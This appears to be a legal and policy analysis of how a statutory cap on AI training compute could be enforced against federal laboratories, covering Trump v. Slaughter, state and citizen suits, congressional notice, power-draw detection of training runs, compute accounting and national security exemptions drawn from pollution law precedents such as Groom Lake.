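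The Justice Department's theory had left its client, EPA, without a remedy. A compute statute could avoid this by pausing the run and giving the recipient of a stop order a hearing within days. That would answer the due process objection without depending on a suit that the Justice Department will not bring. The Energy Department, unlike TVA, generally relies on the Justice Department's lawyers, so it would be much less likely to sue the regulator against that department's instructions. If it did, the 2002 ruling would not bind the judge, because the Energy Department's largest clusters are in California, Illinois, New Mexico and Tennessee, all outside the Eleventh Circuit.

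### After *Trump v. Slaughter*

Until recently, the obvious way to protect a regulator from the President was to make it an independent commission, whose members he could remove only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". The Supreme Court ruled out that design for most regulators on 29 June 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*. President Trump had fired two members of the Federal Trade Commission because their service did not fit his administration's priorities, and one of them, Rebecca Slaughter, sued. Six justices held that the restriction on removing her was unconstitutional and overruled *Humphrey's Executor* (1935), the precedent that had supported such restrictions for ninety years.

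Chief Justice Roberts treated three of the Commission's powers as executive: making binding rules, deciding violations in its own proceedings, and suing in the name of the United States. A body that licensed training runs would need at least the first two. The NRC's members are protected from removal by the same statutory wording that protected Slaughter, and that protection seems unlikely to survive. President Trump had already dismissed one of them, Christopher Hanson, in June 2025.

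The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) notes that, on the same day it decided *Slaughter*, the Court upheld removal protection for the Federal Reserve's governors because of the Federal Reserve's distinct history. A new AI commission would have no comparable history.

The ruling means the President can now dismiss a commissioner who fines the Energy Department under a compute cap. On OLC's reasoning, he could already have overruled the fine, but dismissal also has the less visible effect of warning the commissioner's successor.

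The less obvious effect is on lawsuits between agencies. In the TVA case, the Justice Department had conceded that courts could hear a dispute between agencies if one was an independent regulator whose heads the President could not freely remove. OLC had taken a stricter view in 1989, counting even those regulators as part of the executive branch. Before June 2026, a drafter could have designed an AI commission to fit the concession and hoped that a judge would accept it. If the President can remove the commissioners at will, little of the concession remains. By the same logic, more commissions now fall under the mandatory part of Executive Order 12146, so the Attorney General would settle their legal disputes too.

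Congress can also protect an agency's independence without restricting removal. It can require Senate confirmation, a minimum number of members before a commission may act, or a supermajority vote. The Congressional Research Service lists all three as options that the decision appears to leave open, but warns that such rules can stop an agency from acting quickly or at all.

How much a President can weaken the cap by leaving a commission's seats empty depends on the commission's job. If its job is to punish violations, the cap goes unenforced. If nobody may train above the cap without its licence, no licences are issued and the cap stands. A licensing design therefore holds up better against a hostile President, although he could still appoint compliant members or tell the Energy Department to train above the cap without a licence.

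The drafter also has to plan for a court striking down part of the statute. The Supreme Court has usually struck down only the invalid removal protection and kept the rest of the agency, so a President can gain control of powers that Congress meant for independent officials. Justice Gorsuch, who agreed with the result in *Slaughter*, asked whether Congress would have delegated so much power had it known the protection would be struck down. A compute statute could provide in advance that if a court strikes down the commission's safeguards, the power to license exceptions lapses and the numerical limit remains.

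Requiring the President to overrule the regulator in writing, within a few days and with a copy to Congress, would make overruling politically harder. Since the decision would still be his, the requirement should pass the test OLC applied in 1997. OLC's 1994 opinion weighs against it, because OLC objected to Congress prescribing how the President resolves disputes. The requirement is still worth including, in its own section so that losing it would not affect the rest of the statute.

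### States

A state faces none of these constitutional difficulties. It is plainly a separate party from the Energy Department, and neither the President nor the Attorney General can tell it to drop a case. Courts also accept that a state suffers an injury when someone violates its laws.

Under RCRA, EPA can approve a state's hazardous waste programme to operate in place of the federal one. The state then issues permits to federal and private sites and imposes fines on them, while EPA keeps its own power to enforce. This adds an enforcer outside the federal government for the national minimum standards. Because EPA must approve the programme, a state cannot use it to weaken those standards.

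The federal government complained that states would use fines to raise revenue. The record before 1992 gave this little support, because states sought only small penalties from federal sites. But agencies at that time disputed that they owed anything.

The complaint has more force for compute. A fine set at the market price of computing time could reach $55 million for a single run of 10^26 operations, which would give a state a much larger financial incentive to enforce than it had over a mislabelled drum of hazardous waste. The simplest answer is to send the penalties to the United States Treasury and let the state recover its costs.

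State enforcement also raises practical objections. Only a handful of states have a large government cluster, and the laboratories are major employers there. New Mexico's governor might hesitate to fine Los Alamos for the same reason some states went easy on their biggest factories. State officials also lack experience with AI training, though some are starting to gain it. Under SB 53, California's emergency services office already receives reports of serious AI incidents.

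Congress could also let state attorneys general sue in federal court to enforce the federal cap, as it has done for children's online privacy. That would prevent fifty different limits. But a state suing under a federal statute has to show how the violation hurt it or its residents, which is difficult when the violation is a training run. A state enforcing its own approved law, with the same cap as the federal one, would avoid this problem. Enforcing that law against a federal laboratory would require Congress to clearly grant states authority over federal sites and to waive immunity from fines.

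### Private plaintiffs

Most major environmental statutes, including the Clean Air Act, allow citizens to sue federal agencies without anyone's permission. TVA's settlement with environmental groups shows that such plaintiffs can remain in a dispute after the federal regulator has run out of remedies. Several limits on these suits would be especially restrictive for compute.

Under the Clean Water Act, a citizen must notify the violator, EPA and the state sixty days before suing. RCRA requires sixty days' notice for many violations and ninety for suits over dangerous sites, but it allows a suit immediately after notice if the violation concerns hazardous waste. Courts enforce these notice periods strictly. In *Hallstrom v. Tillamook County* (1989), dairy farmers sued over the landfill next door after notifying the county but not the state or EPA. They won at trial, but the Supreme Court held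 that the judge should have dismissed the case.

With a sixty-day notice period, a violation during a twelve-day computing run would be over before a plaintiff could file, and *Gwaltney of Smithfield v. Chesapeake Bay Foundation* (1987) would be an obstacle to the suit. Gwaltney ran a meat-packing plant in Virginia that had repeatedly violated its water permit. Its last recorded violation came in May 1984, a few weeks before two environmental groups sued. The Clean Water Act allows suits against anyone "alleged to be in violation", and the Supreme Court read the present tense to mean that a private plaintiff must allege in good faith that the violation is continuing or likely to recur. The Court added that the notice period exists to give violators time to comply and make a suit unnecessary.

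In response to *Gwaltney*, Congress used the FFCA to allow fines for single past violations, but it left RCRA's citizen suit section in the present tense. The change clearly helps EPA and the states but probably not private plaintiffs. By contrast, Congress amended the Clean Air Act's citizen suit section in 1990 to cover past violations if there is evidence that they were repeated. A compute statute should cover a single completed run and shorten the sixty-day notice period to a day or two.

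Congress cannot remove the injury requirement by wording a statute better, because the requirement comes from Article III. In *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife*, decided four months before the FFCA became law, the Supreme Court held that a plaintiff needs a concrete injury that the defendant caused and a court can remedy. Congress cannot give everybody a right to make the executive branch follow the law. In *Steel Co. v. Citizens for a Better Environment* (1998), the Court added that a penalty paid to the Treasury does not remedy the injury of a plaintiff who complains only of a violation that has ended.

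In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), the Court illustrated the rule with a factory that pollutes land in Maine. The landowner can sue, but a resident of Hawaii who is merely offended by the lawbreaking cannot. A training run on El Capitan leaves almost everyone in the position of the Hawaiian. The people with the best claims to an injury are these:

- **Neighbours of the cluster:** They could complain of the heat, noise, water use or power-plant exhaust that goes with a very large run. The harm need not be the one that the cap is meant to prevent. In *Duke Power v. Carolina Environmental Study Group* (1978), people living near planned nuclear plants challenged a federal limit on liability for accidents, and the Court let them do so because the plants would warm the local lakes. The weak point is the remedy. If a judge stopped the run, the laboratory could use the same chips for physics, and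 the neighbours would notice no difference.
- **Competitors:** A company that obeys the cap could object when a laboratory sells time on Lux for runs above it. The Supreme Court accepted a similar claim in 1970 from data processing firms, after a federal regulator let banks sell data processing. A claim of this kind would not reach a weapons laboratory that trains models for itself.
- **People at risk from the model:** Courts sometimes accept an increased risk as an injury. In 2006 the appeals court in Washington heard a challenge to exemptions for an ozone-depleting pesticide because the evidence suggested that two to four of the environmental group's half a million members would develop skin cancer. There is no accepted estimate of that sort for an AI model, and the danger that worries supporters of a cap most, a catastrophe that affects everyone, is the hardest to present as anybody's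 particular injury.
- **People whom the agency refuses information:** In *Federal Election Commission v. Akins* (1998), the Court held that voters could sue over records that a statute entitled them to see. If a compute law required agencies to publish the size of their unclassified runs, a researcher whom the laboratory turned away would have a plausible injury. *TransUnion* has made such claims harder, because plaintiffs may have to show what they lost by not having the information.

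Secrecy makes all these cases harder. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), lawyers and journalists challenged a surveillance programme and lost because they could not show that the government had intercepted their communications or certainly would. Neighbours of a closed facility may similarly know that it uses a great deal of electricity but be unable to allege that a training run used it.

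Plaintiffs should also base a suit on the cap itself, not only on a regulator's order. Office of Legal Counsel lawyers noted in 1997 that a pending citizen suit would not prevent the President from telling EPA to suspend or withdraw the order the suit relied on. The President cannot do the same to a limit Congress wrote into the statute.

Congress could offer a reward for suing contractors. Under the False Claims Act, private people sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of what they recover, and in 2000 the Supreme Court held that this share gives them the stake that Article III requires. An engineer at a laboratory operator would know more about an illegal run than any neighbour. Such suits cannot work against the agency itself, because the plaintiff would be suing the government on the government's behalf. Opponents, whom *Slaughter* will probably encourage, argue that these suits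 give executive power to people the President did not appoint.

The main reason to include private plaintiffs is therefore to enforce limits on unclassified work. They could catch an overrun at Oak Ridge that its managers published or a customer advertised, but they would rarely catch one inside a secure facility.

### Congress

Congress can act against an agency without a judge, and its threats may influence a weapons laboratory more than a fine would. Committees with access to classified programmes can ask what the laboratory has been training on its El Capitan supercomputer, and they also write the laboratory's next budget.

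Congress cannot stop a particular run without passing a law. *INS v. Chadha* (1983) struck down the legislative veto, which had let one or both houses cancel executive decisions by vote alone. A law can still require an agency to notify Congress and then wait, as Presidents must do before large arms sales, usually for thirty days. A compute statute could require a laboratory to notify the relevant committees thirty days before any run near the cap, which would give members time to object in public or in a closed hearing. To block the run, they would need a bill that the President will sign or a two-thirds vote in each house to override his veto.

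Congress can also gather facts itself. In *Slaughter* the Court distinguished the power to bring suits from powers "of an investigative and informative nature", which an office may use to help Congress legislate. An audit office inside the legislative branch, such as the Government Accountability Office, could therefore count operations and publish its findings without raising a question about the President's control. It could not impose fines, because the Court held in 1986 that Congress may not give an officer it can remove the power to execute laws. The FFCA also uses reports, requiring each affected agency's chief financial officer to tell Congress every year what fines the agency incurred over mixed radioactive and hazardous waste.

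Congress does not always support enforcement. Its appropriation for fiscal year 2000 barred the Defense Department from paying any environmental fine at a military installation unless a law specifically authorised the payment. The Office of Legal Counsel decided that EPA could fine the department over fuel tanks, but left open whether this clause stopped the department from paying. A bill then before the Senate would have limited the ban to larger penalties, mainly those of $1.5 million or more.

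A few lines in a spending bill can cancel a power that took two decades of litigation to establish. The drafter of a compute cap cannot stop a later Congress from doing this, but can make it harder to do unnoticed. The statute should state that it specifically authorises agencies to pay penalties under the cap. That would satisfy the wording Congress used in 1999, and a later sponsor would have to name the cap to block payment.

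### Dividing the work

| Enforcer | Who can call it off | What the statute must supply | Where it is most useful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal regulator | The President or the Attorney General | Clear power to license, order and fine agencies | Refusing or pausing a run, including a classified one |
| State | The state's own officials | Authority over federal sites and a waiver for fines | Fining a past overrun when Washington will not |
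| Private plaintiff | Nobody, though an existing government suit can block a new one | A waiver, short notice and cover for past runs | Unclassified runs and withheld information |
| Congress | Its own majority, or the President by vetoing a bill | Advance notice and regular reports | Classified runs that the President supports |

The regulator should control licensing, because only it can act before a run begins and has staff who could follow the technical argument. But if Congress relies on the regulator alone, the cap will bind the Energy Department only as long as the President wants it to. The most valuable addition is letting approved states impose fines for past overruns, since a new President cannot withdraw that power by changing policy or replacing commissioners.

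A compute law should also limit when one enforcer can block another's suit. Under RCRA, citizens cannot sue while EPA or a state is already diligently prosecuting the violator in court. That rule is sensible for private companies, but in a compute law a regulator friendly to the agency could block a strong case by opening a weak one. Only an enforcer outside the executive branch should be able to displace a suit against a federal agency, and a settlement between two federal agencies should not count as prosecution.

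## Reporting and inspection at closed sites

Regulators, states and private plaintiffs can act only on violations they know about, and weapons plants are closed to the public. Hazardous waste law gives regulators a right to enter federal sites and requires agencies to list what they hold there. A compute law could copy both provisions, but an agency could complete thirty twelve-day training runs between yearly inspections. The law would also need to require continuous records while the machines run, and inspectors with the clearances to read them.

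### Yearly inspections and public lists

Section 3007 of RCRA lets inspectors from EPA, and from states with approved programmes, enter a waste site at reasonable times, take samples and copy records about the waste. EPA must inspect federal hazardous waste treatment, storage and disposal sites every year, but private ones only every two years. The FFCA made the inspected agency repay EPA for the inspection. According to the conference report that EPA reproduces, the Senate bill called for a yearly inspection under six environmental statutes, with a groundwater analysis each time and public records of the results. The final Act covers only hazardous waste and requires a full groundwater evaluation only at the first inspection.

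Repayment by the inspected agency protects the inspections from cuts to EPA's own budget. It creates no conflict of interest because the agency does not choose the inspector. Monitoring a computing cluster all year would cost more than one visit to a waste site, so a compute regulator needs the same rule even more than EPA did.

Every two years, each agency must also send EPA an inventory of the places where it keeps or once kept hazardous waste. This requirement is in section 3016, which EPA's *Resource Conservation and Recovery Act (RCRA) and Federal Facilities* lists among the provisions that apply to federal agencies. If an agency does not send an inventory, EPA can compile one itself. In 1986 Congress told EPA to gather these and other reports into a public list, the Federal Agency Hazardous Waste Compliance Docket, and to publish the additions every six months. The docket now has more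 than 2,000 sites.

A docket of government clusters could list each machine's location, agency, operator and approximate capacity. This would reveal nothing new about El Capitan, since Livermore already publishes its chip count. Intelligence agencies would need a classified annex that the regulator could read.

The FFCA required a more detailed inventory of mixed radioactive and hazardous waste. The Energy Department had 180 days to send EPA and the governors of the affected states a state-by-state report describing each type of waste at each site, the amount in storage and the amount it expected to produce over the next five years. EPA's *Federal Facilities Compliance Act Table* lists a second inventory, of treatment capacity and technologies. EPA and the states then had 90 days to comment, and they kept their power to request more information.

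The department also had to list waste it had not yet sampled and analysed, so it could not omit waste merely because the contents were unknown. A compute register could likewise require a laboratory to declare any computing time it cannot match to a known job.

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would require each country to register the location, type, number and connections of the chips in its larger clusters within 120 days, with serial numbers where it has them, and to update the register at least every 90 days. Each country would also give 14 days' notice before moving chips. Broken chips would count as working until the treaty's technical body certified their destruction, so that a country could not report working chips as broken and install them elsewhere.

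### Classified material and clearances

RCRA lets inspectors enter sites and copy waste records, but it does not entitle them to see secrets. Under Section 1006, the Atomic Energy Act prevails wherever it conflicts with RCRA. That act classes information about the design and manufacture of nuclear weapons as "Restricted Data" and generally requires a background investigation before anyone may see it. An inspector may therefore copy waste records that contain Restricted Data only with a clearance and a need to know. The Superfund law, which governs the cleanup of old waste sites, expressly applies the same rules to access under it.

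The Energy Department once argued that the Atomic Energy Act entirely exempted its Y-12 weapons plant at Oak Ridge from RCRA, the federal waste law. A federal court in Tennessee rejected that argument in 1984, in *Legal Environmental Assistance Foundation v. Hodel*. Secrecy can limit what an inspector sees at such a plant, but the plant must still comply with RCRA.

A weapons plant can often admit an inspector who lacks a clearance by providing an escort and covering classified equipment, because the waste drums the inspector needs to see are usually not secret. On a classified cluster, the computing job the inspector needs to check is itself secret, so covering it would prevent the inspection.

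The Energy Department controls access to its Restricted Data, so it has a say in who inspects it and could delay a compute regulator by processing clearances slowly. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which Congress created in 1988 to oversee safety at the department's weapons sites, is a useful precedent. It keeps resident inspectors at some of the sites, including Los Alamos. In 2018 the department issued an order that narrowed the board's access to information, and Congress responded in the defence authorisation act for 2020 by requiring "prompt and unfettered access" to facilities, staff and information. The board can only make recommendations, but a compute statute should grant access in the same words, set a deadline for clearance decisions and deny a licence to any run that no cleared inspector has been able to examine.

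The draft agreement already requires a country to show inspectors all of its training code and data before any run large enough to need approval. If the country did not give them enough access, the inspecting body could refuse the run. Inspectors would work under supervision, with a log of what they opened, and could not take data or storage devices out of the building. Scher and colleagues write that these limits are meant to protect classified data, among other secrets.

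Under the treaty, sites that matter to national security would get lighter treatment, with more automated monitoring and less physical access for foreign inspectors. Scher and colleagues concede that armies and intelligence agencies may want no monitoring at all, and that unequal treatment may look unfair. As a safeguard, they would require chips to be switched off, under continuous checks, if the monitoring cannot give enough assurance. An American statute should keep that safeguard, but it has less reason to limit physical access. The treaty has to protect American secrets from Chinese inspectors, whereas a domestic regulator can send Americans with clearances.

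### What shows from outside

Outsiders can often sample pollution long after a plant released it, but a training run leaves behind logs, which the laboratory keeps, and a model that fits on a few disks. An outside observer might detect the cluster's electricity use, heat and network traffic. A classified machine normally has no connection to the public internet, so its traffic stays in the building.

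The contrast with waste law is limited, because many waste violations also leave no trace outside the site. For example, EPA's rules limit the storage of some wastes to one year, but a drum kept in a shed for two years may contaminate nothing. An inspector finds the violation by going inside and reading the label. RCRA is therefore a better model for compute than the Clean Air Act, whose standards mostly concern emissions.

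Evidence gathered from outside a site could also mislead pollution investigators. Before the 1989 raid on Rocky Flats, an FBI aircraft flew over the plant with an infrared camera to check whether an incinerator was running secretly at night. The images helped justify the search, but Rockwell's guilty plea did not include a charge of secret burning. Heat from a data centre is just as ambiguous, since it shows that the chips are busy but not what they are computing.

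Outside evidence is more useful for finding undeclared clusters. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a review of published methods, concludes that observers could find most facilities of about 10,000 H100-equivalents, which draw some 10 megawatts, if the owner does not try to hide them. The main clue is cooling equipment visible in satellite images. The 10,000 figure rests on a single study. Cooling for 1,000 chips resembles that of a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container. The paper suggests that even much larger sites could escape notice if their owners deliberately concealed them.

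Whether that is good enough depends on the cap. At peak speed, 1,000 H100s would need more than three years to perform 10^26 operations, so a cluster too small to spot could hardly break a cap at that level. But it could reach 10^24 operations, the level of the draft agreement's ban, in about twelve days. The lower the cap, the more the regulator has to rely on chip registers and purchase records to find the machines.

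### Reading a training run from its power use

When a machine's location is well known, as with El Capitan, the inspector has to find out what it is running. Several experiments in 2026 found that electricity use reveals this better than one might expect.

In most large training runs, thousands of chips compute and then exchange results about once a second, so their power draw rises and falls in a steady rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents a detector for this rhythm that needs only a meter on the building's power supply. It caught at least 96 percent of undisguised runs, with a 1 percent false-alarm rate. Disguising a run could defeat it in some cases, but in small-scale tests this nearly doubled the computation needed, or increased it further. The power data came from a simulation rather than a real data centre, and other loads with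 a regular cycle also set off the detector. Such false alarms are a serious problem at weapons laboratories, because many physics simulations also alternate between calculating and exchanging data.

A probe on each chip's power cable gives a clearer signal. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped one around the power cable of a single NVIDIA H200 and recorded it for five seconds at a time. A program trained on the recordings distinguished between AI training, running finished models and other computing with 97 percent accuracy on models it had not seen. They also tried four ways of disguising training, which slowed it by 28 to 69 percent. The strongest version of the detector still caught at least 98 percent of cases.

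Inspectors could instead record a GPU's supply current while it runs the work a laboratory has declared, then flag any later signal that looks different. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested this on one GPU. The check flagged at least 99.9 percent of the recorded stretches that contained training and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. This suits a classified site because inspectors can compare signals without reading the code. But it works only if the original recordings are complete and honest. An incomplete set produces constant alarms, which reveal the mistake, but a corrupted set can make the check miss training without any warning. Cleared inspectors would therefore have to know exactly what was running while they made the recordings. They would also need a great many recordings at Livermore, where scientists run many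 different simulations.

These experiments used NVIDIA chips, but the largest government machines now running use chips from AMD or Intel. El Capitan's chips combine a CPU and a GPU, so a probe would pick up both. Somebody would have to repeat the tests on AMD and Intel hardware before a statute relied on them.

Power is a poor guide to how much computing took place. The energy an operation needs depends on the number format, the data and the chip's voltage, all of which the operator controls. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) reports measurements on NVIDIA A100s and calculates that, in the worst case, a power record alone could not rule out hidden work as large as the machine's entire declared capacity. The uncertainty shrank to a small fraction of that when the inspector could also re-run the declared work and impose other conditions. Inspectors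 therefore cannot enforce a cap in FLOP using power records alone.

Measuring power use can expose secrets. Gargiulo and Kulp note that other researchers have used physical signals from chips to reconstruct the design of AI models and even users' text. A weapons laboratory could reasonably object to fast recorders on its machines. But Gargiulo and Kulp's accuracy barely changed when they kept only one reading in 256, so an inspector could use a slower recorder, which would probably reveal less.

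### Accounting for every chip-hour

To verify compliance with a cap, inspectors must establish that no forbidden run took place. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes how to do this by "compute accounting". The operator keeps a register of what its chips did, inspectors check that the register is accurate, and the operator then shows that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a forbidden run.

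A training run of 10^26 operations on Lux, the Oak Ridge cluster, would use about 700,000 node-hours at the chips' peak rating, a fifth of the 3.5 million available in a year. Inspectors could therefore rule out such a run on Lux by verifying a little over four-fifths of the year's computing. To rule out a run of 10^24 operations, they would have to verify about 99.8 percent. Real runs are slower than the peak and use more node-hours, which makes both tasks somewhat easier. But the laboratory could do part of the training on another machine, so the accounts have to cover each model's training on every cluster.

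| Evidence | What it would show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Chip inventory and cameras | How much computing was possible, and that no chips left | Nothing about what the chips did |
| Meter on the building's supply | A rhythm typical of large training runs | Other periodic work can look the same |
| Probe on each chip's supply | Training as opposed to other work | Needs access to every server, and no tests yet on the largest government machines |
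| Readings from the chips' own sensors | Unusual patterns of use, without showing code or data | The operator's software reports them |
| Job logs | Who ran what, and for how long | The laboratory writes them |
| Samples of network traffic | Data and programs that entered and left the servers | The samples may themselves be classified |
| Re-running some declared jobs | Whether the logs are true | Needs a computer that both sides trust |

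The chips' own sensors are the easiest place to start. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) uses nine standard readings, such as temperature, memory use and power, taken once a second. The method needs no access to code, model or training data, which would make it easier for a weapons laboratory to accept. The operator could falsify the readings, so they are best used to decide where inspectors should look more closely.

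Network records are harder to fake if the inspector owns the device that records them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes devices that log random samples of everything going into and out of the AI chips, including the programs they run. Placing these devices between individual chips would be very difficult, and devices placed further out would record less. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) gives only a schematic design for a gateway that would capture a cluster's traffic for later checking. At a classified site, the samples could stay in a sealed store inside the building, where cleared inspectors would open a few at random.

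Inspectors could also re-run part of a training job. They would pick two consecutive saved copies of the model, repeat the training between them with the declared code and data, and check whether the result matches the second copy closely enough. If the United States and China inspected each other this way, they would have difficulty finding a computer that both governments trust with the secrets. An American regulator inspecting a federal laboratory could use its own small cluster in a secure building. Borrowing a cluster from another Energy Department laboratory would be cheaper, but the department would then be checking itself.

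Scher and Thiergart warn that most of the methods they review need years of development. They also argue that physical access can often make up for missing technology, and the law can grant that access before the technology is ready. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission already keeps two resident inspectors at each commercial nuclear plant, according to Scher and colleagues. A compute regulator could post inspectors at Livermore and Oak Ridge to count chips, compare job logs with power records and question the staff who schedule the work.

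To make those records worth checking, the statute should require the laboratory to keep its logs, power data and saved copies of models for several years, and make it a crime to falsify or destroy them. It should also decide who bears the risk of gaps in the records. Under the Clean Water Act, permit holders report their own discharges, and courts generally accept the reports as proof of a violation. A compute law could go further and count any unexplained computing time towards the cap, so that the regulator would not have to prove how the laboratory used it.

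## Drafting the national security exemption

The main pollution statutes all let the President exempt federal sites, and Congress would be very unlikely to bind the weapons laboratories to a compute cap without a similar power. A laboratory would have no reason to hide a run that the President had exempted. Presidents have seldom used the pollution exemptions, and usually only after a lawsuit. They would probably use a compute exemption more often, because a cap could stop an agency from making a weapon at all, while waste law changes how the agency makes it.

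### The clauses compared

OpenJurist's *42 USC 6961* and *42 USC 7418* reproduce the clauses for waste and air. The U.S. Code's *Federal facilities pollution control* contains the water clause, and other parts of the Code contain the clauses for drinking water and Superfund cleanups.

| Statute | Who decides | Test | What the President may exempt | Longest term | Report to Congress | Does lack of money count? |
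|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RCRA, section 6001 | President | Paramount interest of the United States | A solid waste management facility | One year, renewable | Each January, until 2000 | Only if Congress failed to provide money he had requested |
| Clean Air Act, section 118 | President | Paramount interest | An emission source | One year, renewable | Each January | Same rule |
| Clean Water Act, section 313 | President | Paramount interest | An effluent source | One year, renewable | Each January | Same rule |
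| Safe Drinking Water Act, section 1447 | President | Paramount interest | Any executive branch facility | One year, renewable | Each January | Same rule |
| Superfund, section 120(j) | President | National security interests | A named Energy or Defense Department site | One year, renewable | Within 30 days | Same rule |

None of the clauses defines "paramount interest" or requires a hearing. President Carter's Executive Order 12088 fills some of the gap by requiring agencies to send their requests through the Office of Management and Budget and giving EPA a chance to object. A later President could drop that step, so a compute statute should itself require the regulator's written opinion.

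The funding rule stops an agency from neglecting its compliance budget and then claiming an exemption for lack of money. An equivalent rule for compute would stop a laboratory from claiming an exemption because it had never bought power meters or hired staff to keep its logs.

Congress also barred the President from exempting federal sites from the Clean Air Act's standards for new sources, and from the Clean Water Act's standards for new sources, toxic pollutants and waste sent to public sewage plants. The Congressional Research Service's *Exemptions for Military Activities in Federal Environmental Laws* (2002) describes a separate test for hazardous air pollutants. The President must find both that the technology to meet a standard is unavailable and that national security calls for the exemption, which can last up to two years.

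The Superfund clause covers only two departments. Even when the President exempts a site, Congress intends the cleanup to "proceed as expeditiously as practicable" and expects periodic reports on its progress. A compute exemption could usefully follow this model, so that a laboratory allowed to exceed the cap would still have to secure the model, test it and keep records.

According to the U.S. Code, RCRA's yearly reporting requirement ended on 15 May 2000 under a general law that cut back regular reports to Congress. Bush (2003), in *Message to the Congress on the United States Air Force Operating Location*, still reported an exemption he had granted the previous September. But Congress should not have to rely on voluntary notice, so a compute statute should provide that no general law on reports ends its reporting requirement. It should also require notice before the run starts, because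 notice thirty days after the order, as under Superfund, would be too late for a twelve-day run.

Under the drinking water law's 1974 clause, EPA had to grant a waiver if the Defense Secretary asked for one and the President found it necessary for national security. EPA also had to keep a written record of the reasons, which a judge could examine in private if it was relevant to a case. Congress replaced this clause in 1996, but the older version would suit a compute cap better, because a classified run may leave no other record outside the laboratory.

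### Fort Allen

President Carter made the first well-documented use of these clauses in 1980. His administration planned to move about 2,000 Cuban and Haitian refugees to Fort Allen, a military camp in Puerto Rico, and the Commonwealth objected, partly on environmental grounds. In October Carter issued an executive order exempting the camp from the air, water, noise and waste laws.

A federal court in Puerto Rico upheld the order under the first three laws but not under RCRA, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Puerto Rico v. Muskie*. RCRA let the President exempt only a "solid waste management facility", and Fort Allen did not have one, so he had no power to exempt the camp. The court also held that neither the disaster relief law nor his declaration of an emergency excused the government from studying the move's environmental effects. An appeals court vacated the judgment later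 in 1981, so it is not a precedent, but the lower court's reading of RCRA follows the statute's wording closely.

The same mismatch could arise with compute. If the President could exempt only "a government-owned cluster", he could not exempt a Pentagon training run on rented chips, however urgent. An exemption for one building would also leave unclear whether training that the laboratory did on the same model elsewhere counts toward the cap. Since a cap limits the total computation that goes into a model, the exemption should name the model as well as the facility.

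### Groom Lake

The longest-running exemption covers a secret Air Force base near Groom Lake, Nevada, commonly known as Area 51. Workers there said that employees routinely burned hazardous chemicals in open 55-gallon drums. They blamed the smoke for the deaths of two men, Walter Kasza and Robert Frost, and for injuries to others. According to the Las Vegas Sun's *Toxic data at Area 51 ruled confidential*, Frost had lost a workers' compensation claim before he died.

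In 1994 the workers and the two widows brought two citizen suits under RCRA, neither seeking damages. In *Frost v. Perry* they sued over the Air Force's conduct, seeking a finding that it had violated RCRA, an order against burning and transporting the waste, and civil penalties. In *Kasza v. Browner* they sued EPA for failing to inspect the base, ensure it had a proper inventory, and publish the results.

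The Air Force handed over almost nothing. Its Secretary, Sheila Widnall, invoked the state secrets privilege, a judge-made rule that lets the government keep military secrets out of a lawsuit. The head of the department must personally consider the matter before formally claiming the privilege. A judge then decides whether disclosure would create a reasonable danger to national security, giving the government "the utmost deference". If the judge finds that it would, the privilege applies however much the plaintiff needs the evidence.

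Widnall's claim covered "security sensitive environmental data". In an unclassified statement she explained that chemicals in the soil or water can reveal what a base is able to do. According to Judge Pamela Rymer's opinion in *Kasza v. Browner* (1998), every claim the workers made depended on proving that there was hazardous waste at the base, and the privilege kept out any evidence on the point. The trial judge therefore ruled for the Air Force without a trial.

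The suit against EPA got further. Between December 1994 and March 1995, after the plaintiffs had filed, EPA inspected the base, the Air Force submitted an inventory, and the two signed an agreement on future compliance. These steps disposed of the claims about inspection and inventory, but the judge held that RCRA contained no exception for classified reports. EPA had to publish them unless the President granted an exemption, and the judge gave EPA time to obtain one.

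President Clinton signed the exemption in 1995. It released the base only from rules that would require disclosing classified information to unauthorised people. It left every other legal requirement in force, including the ban on open burning (Federal Register, 1995). The judge then refused to order publication, but declared that EPA had broken the disclosure rules.

### What the appeal settled

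The Ninth Circuit ruled against the workers in January 1998. Their best argument was that Congress had already decided how to handle secrecy under RCRA by letting the President grant an exemption when the paramount interest of the United States required it. The Air Force, they argued, could not get the same result from a declaration by its own Secretary. Judge Rymer disagreed. A statute replaces a judge-made rule only if it addresses the same question directly, and she thought the exemption, which releases a site from its duties, had a different purpose from the state secrets privilege, which keeps evidence out of a lawsuit.

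She acknowledged that a citizen might challenge an exemption as not being in the paramount interest, but added that the privilege might then cover the evidence. In practice, an outsider would have little chance of contesting an exemption at a secret site.

The plaintiffs also argued that a President could not exempt a base from one particular duty and keep renewing the exemption. The court rejected this too, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Kasza v. Browner*, because section 6001 lets the President excuse a site from "a requirement". Judge Tashima agreed with the outcome but thought that withholding the information should require an order from the President, not a declaration by a subordinate. His rule is better for a compute cap because an agency head has an interest in keeping the agency's violations secret. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in November 1998 (Reporters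 Committee for Freedom of the Press, *High court won't review "state secrets" privilege in 'Area 51' case*, 1998).

The same team of Justice Department lawyers represented both EPA and the Air Force in the litigation, and the courts refused to disqualify them. EPA also appealed the ruling that the law required it to publish its own reports. The Ninth Circuit did not decide that question, because Clinton's exemption had made it moot.

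The suits led the government to acknowledge that it had an "operating location near Groom Lake" and that EPA had inspected it. The government still withheld the inspection results and the inventory, and it would not confirm whether there was any hazardous waste there or what the base was called. It denied in court that the site was Area 51. Nevada officials with the right clearances could read the inspection report, but the state's residents could not.

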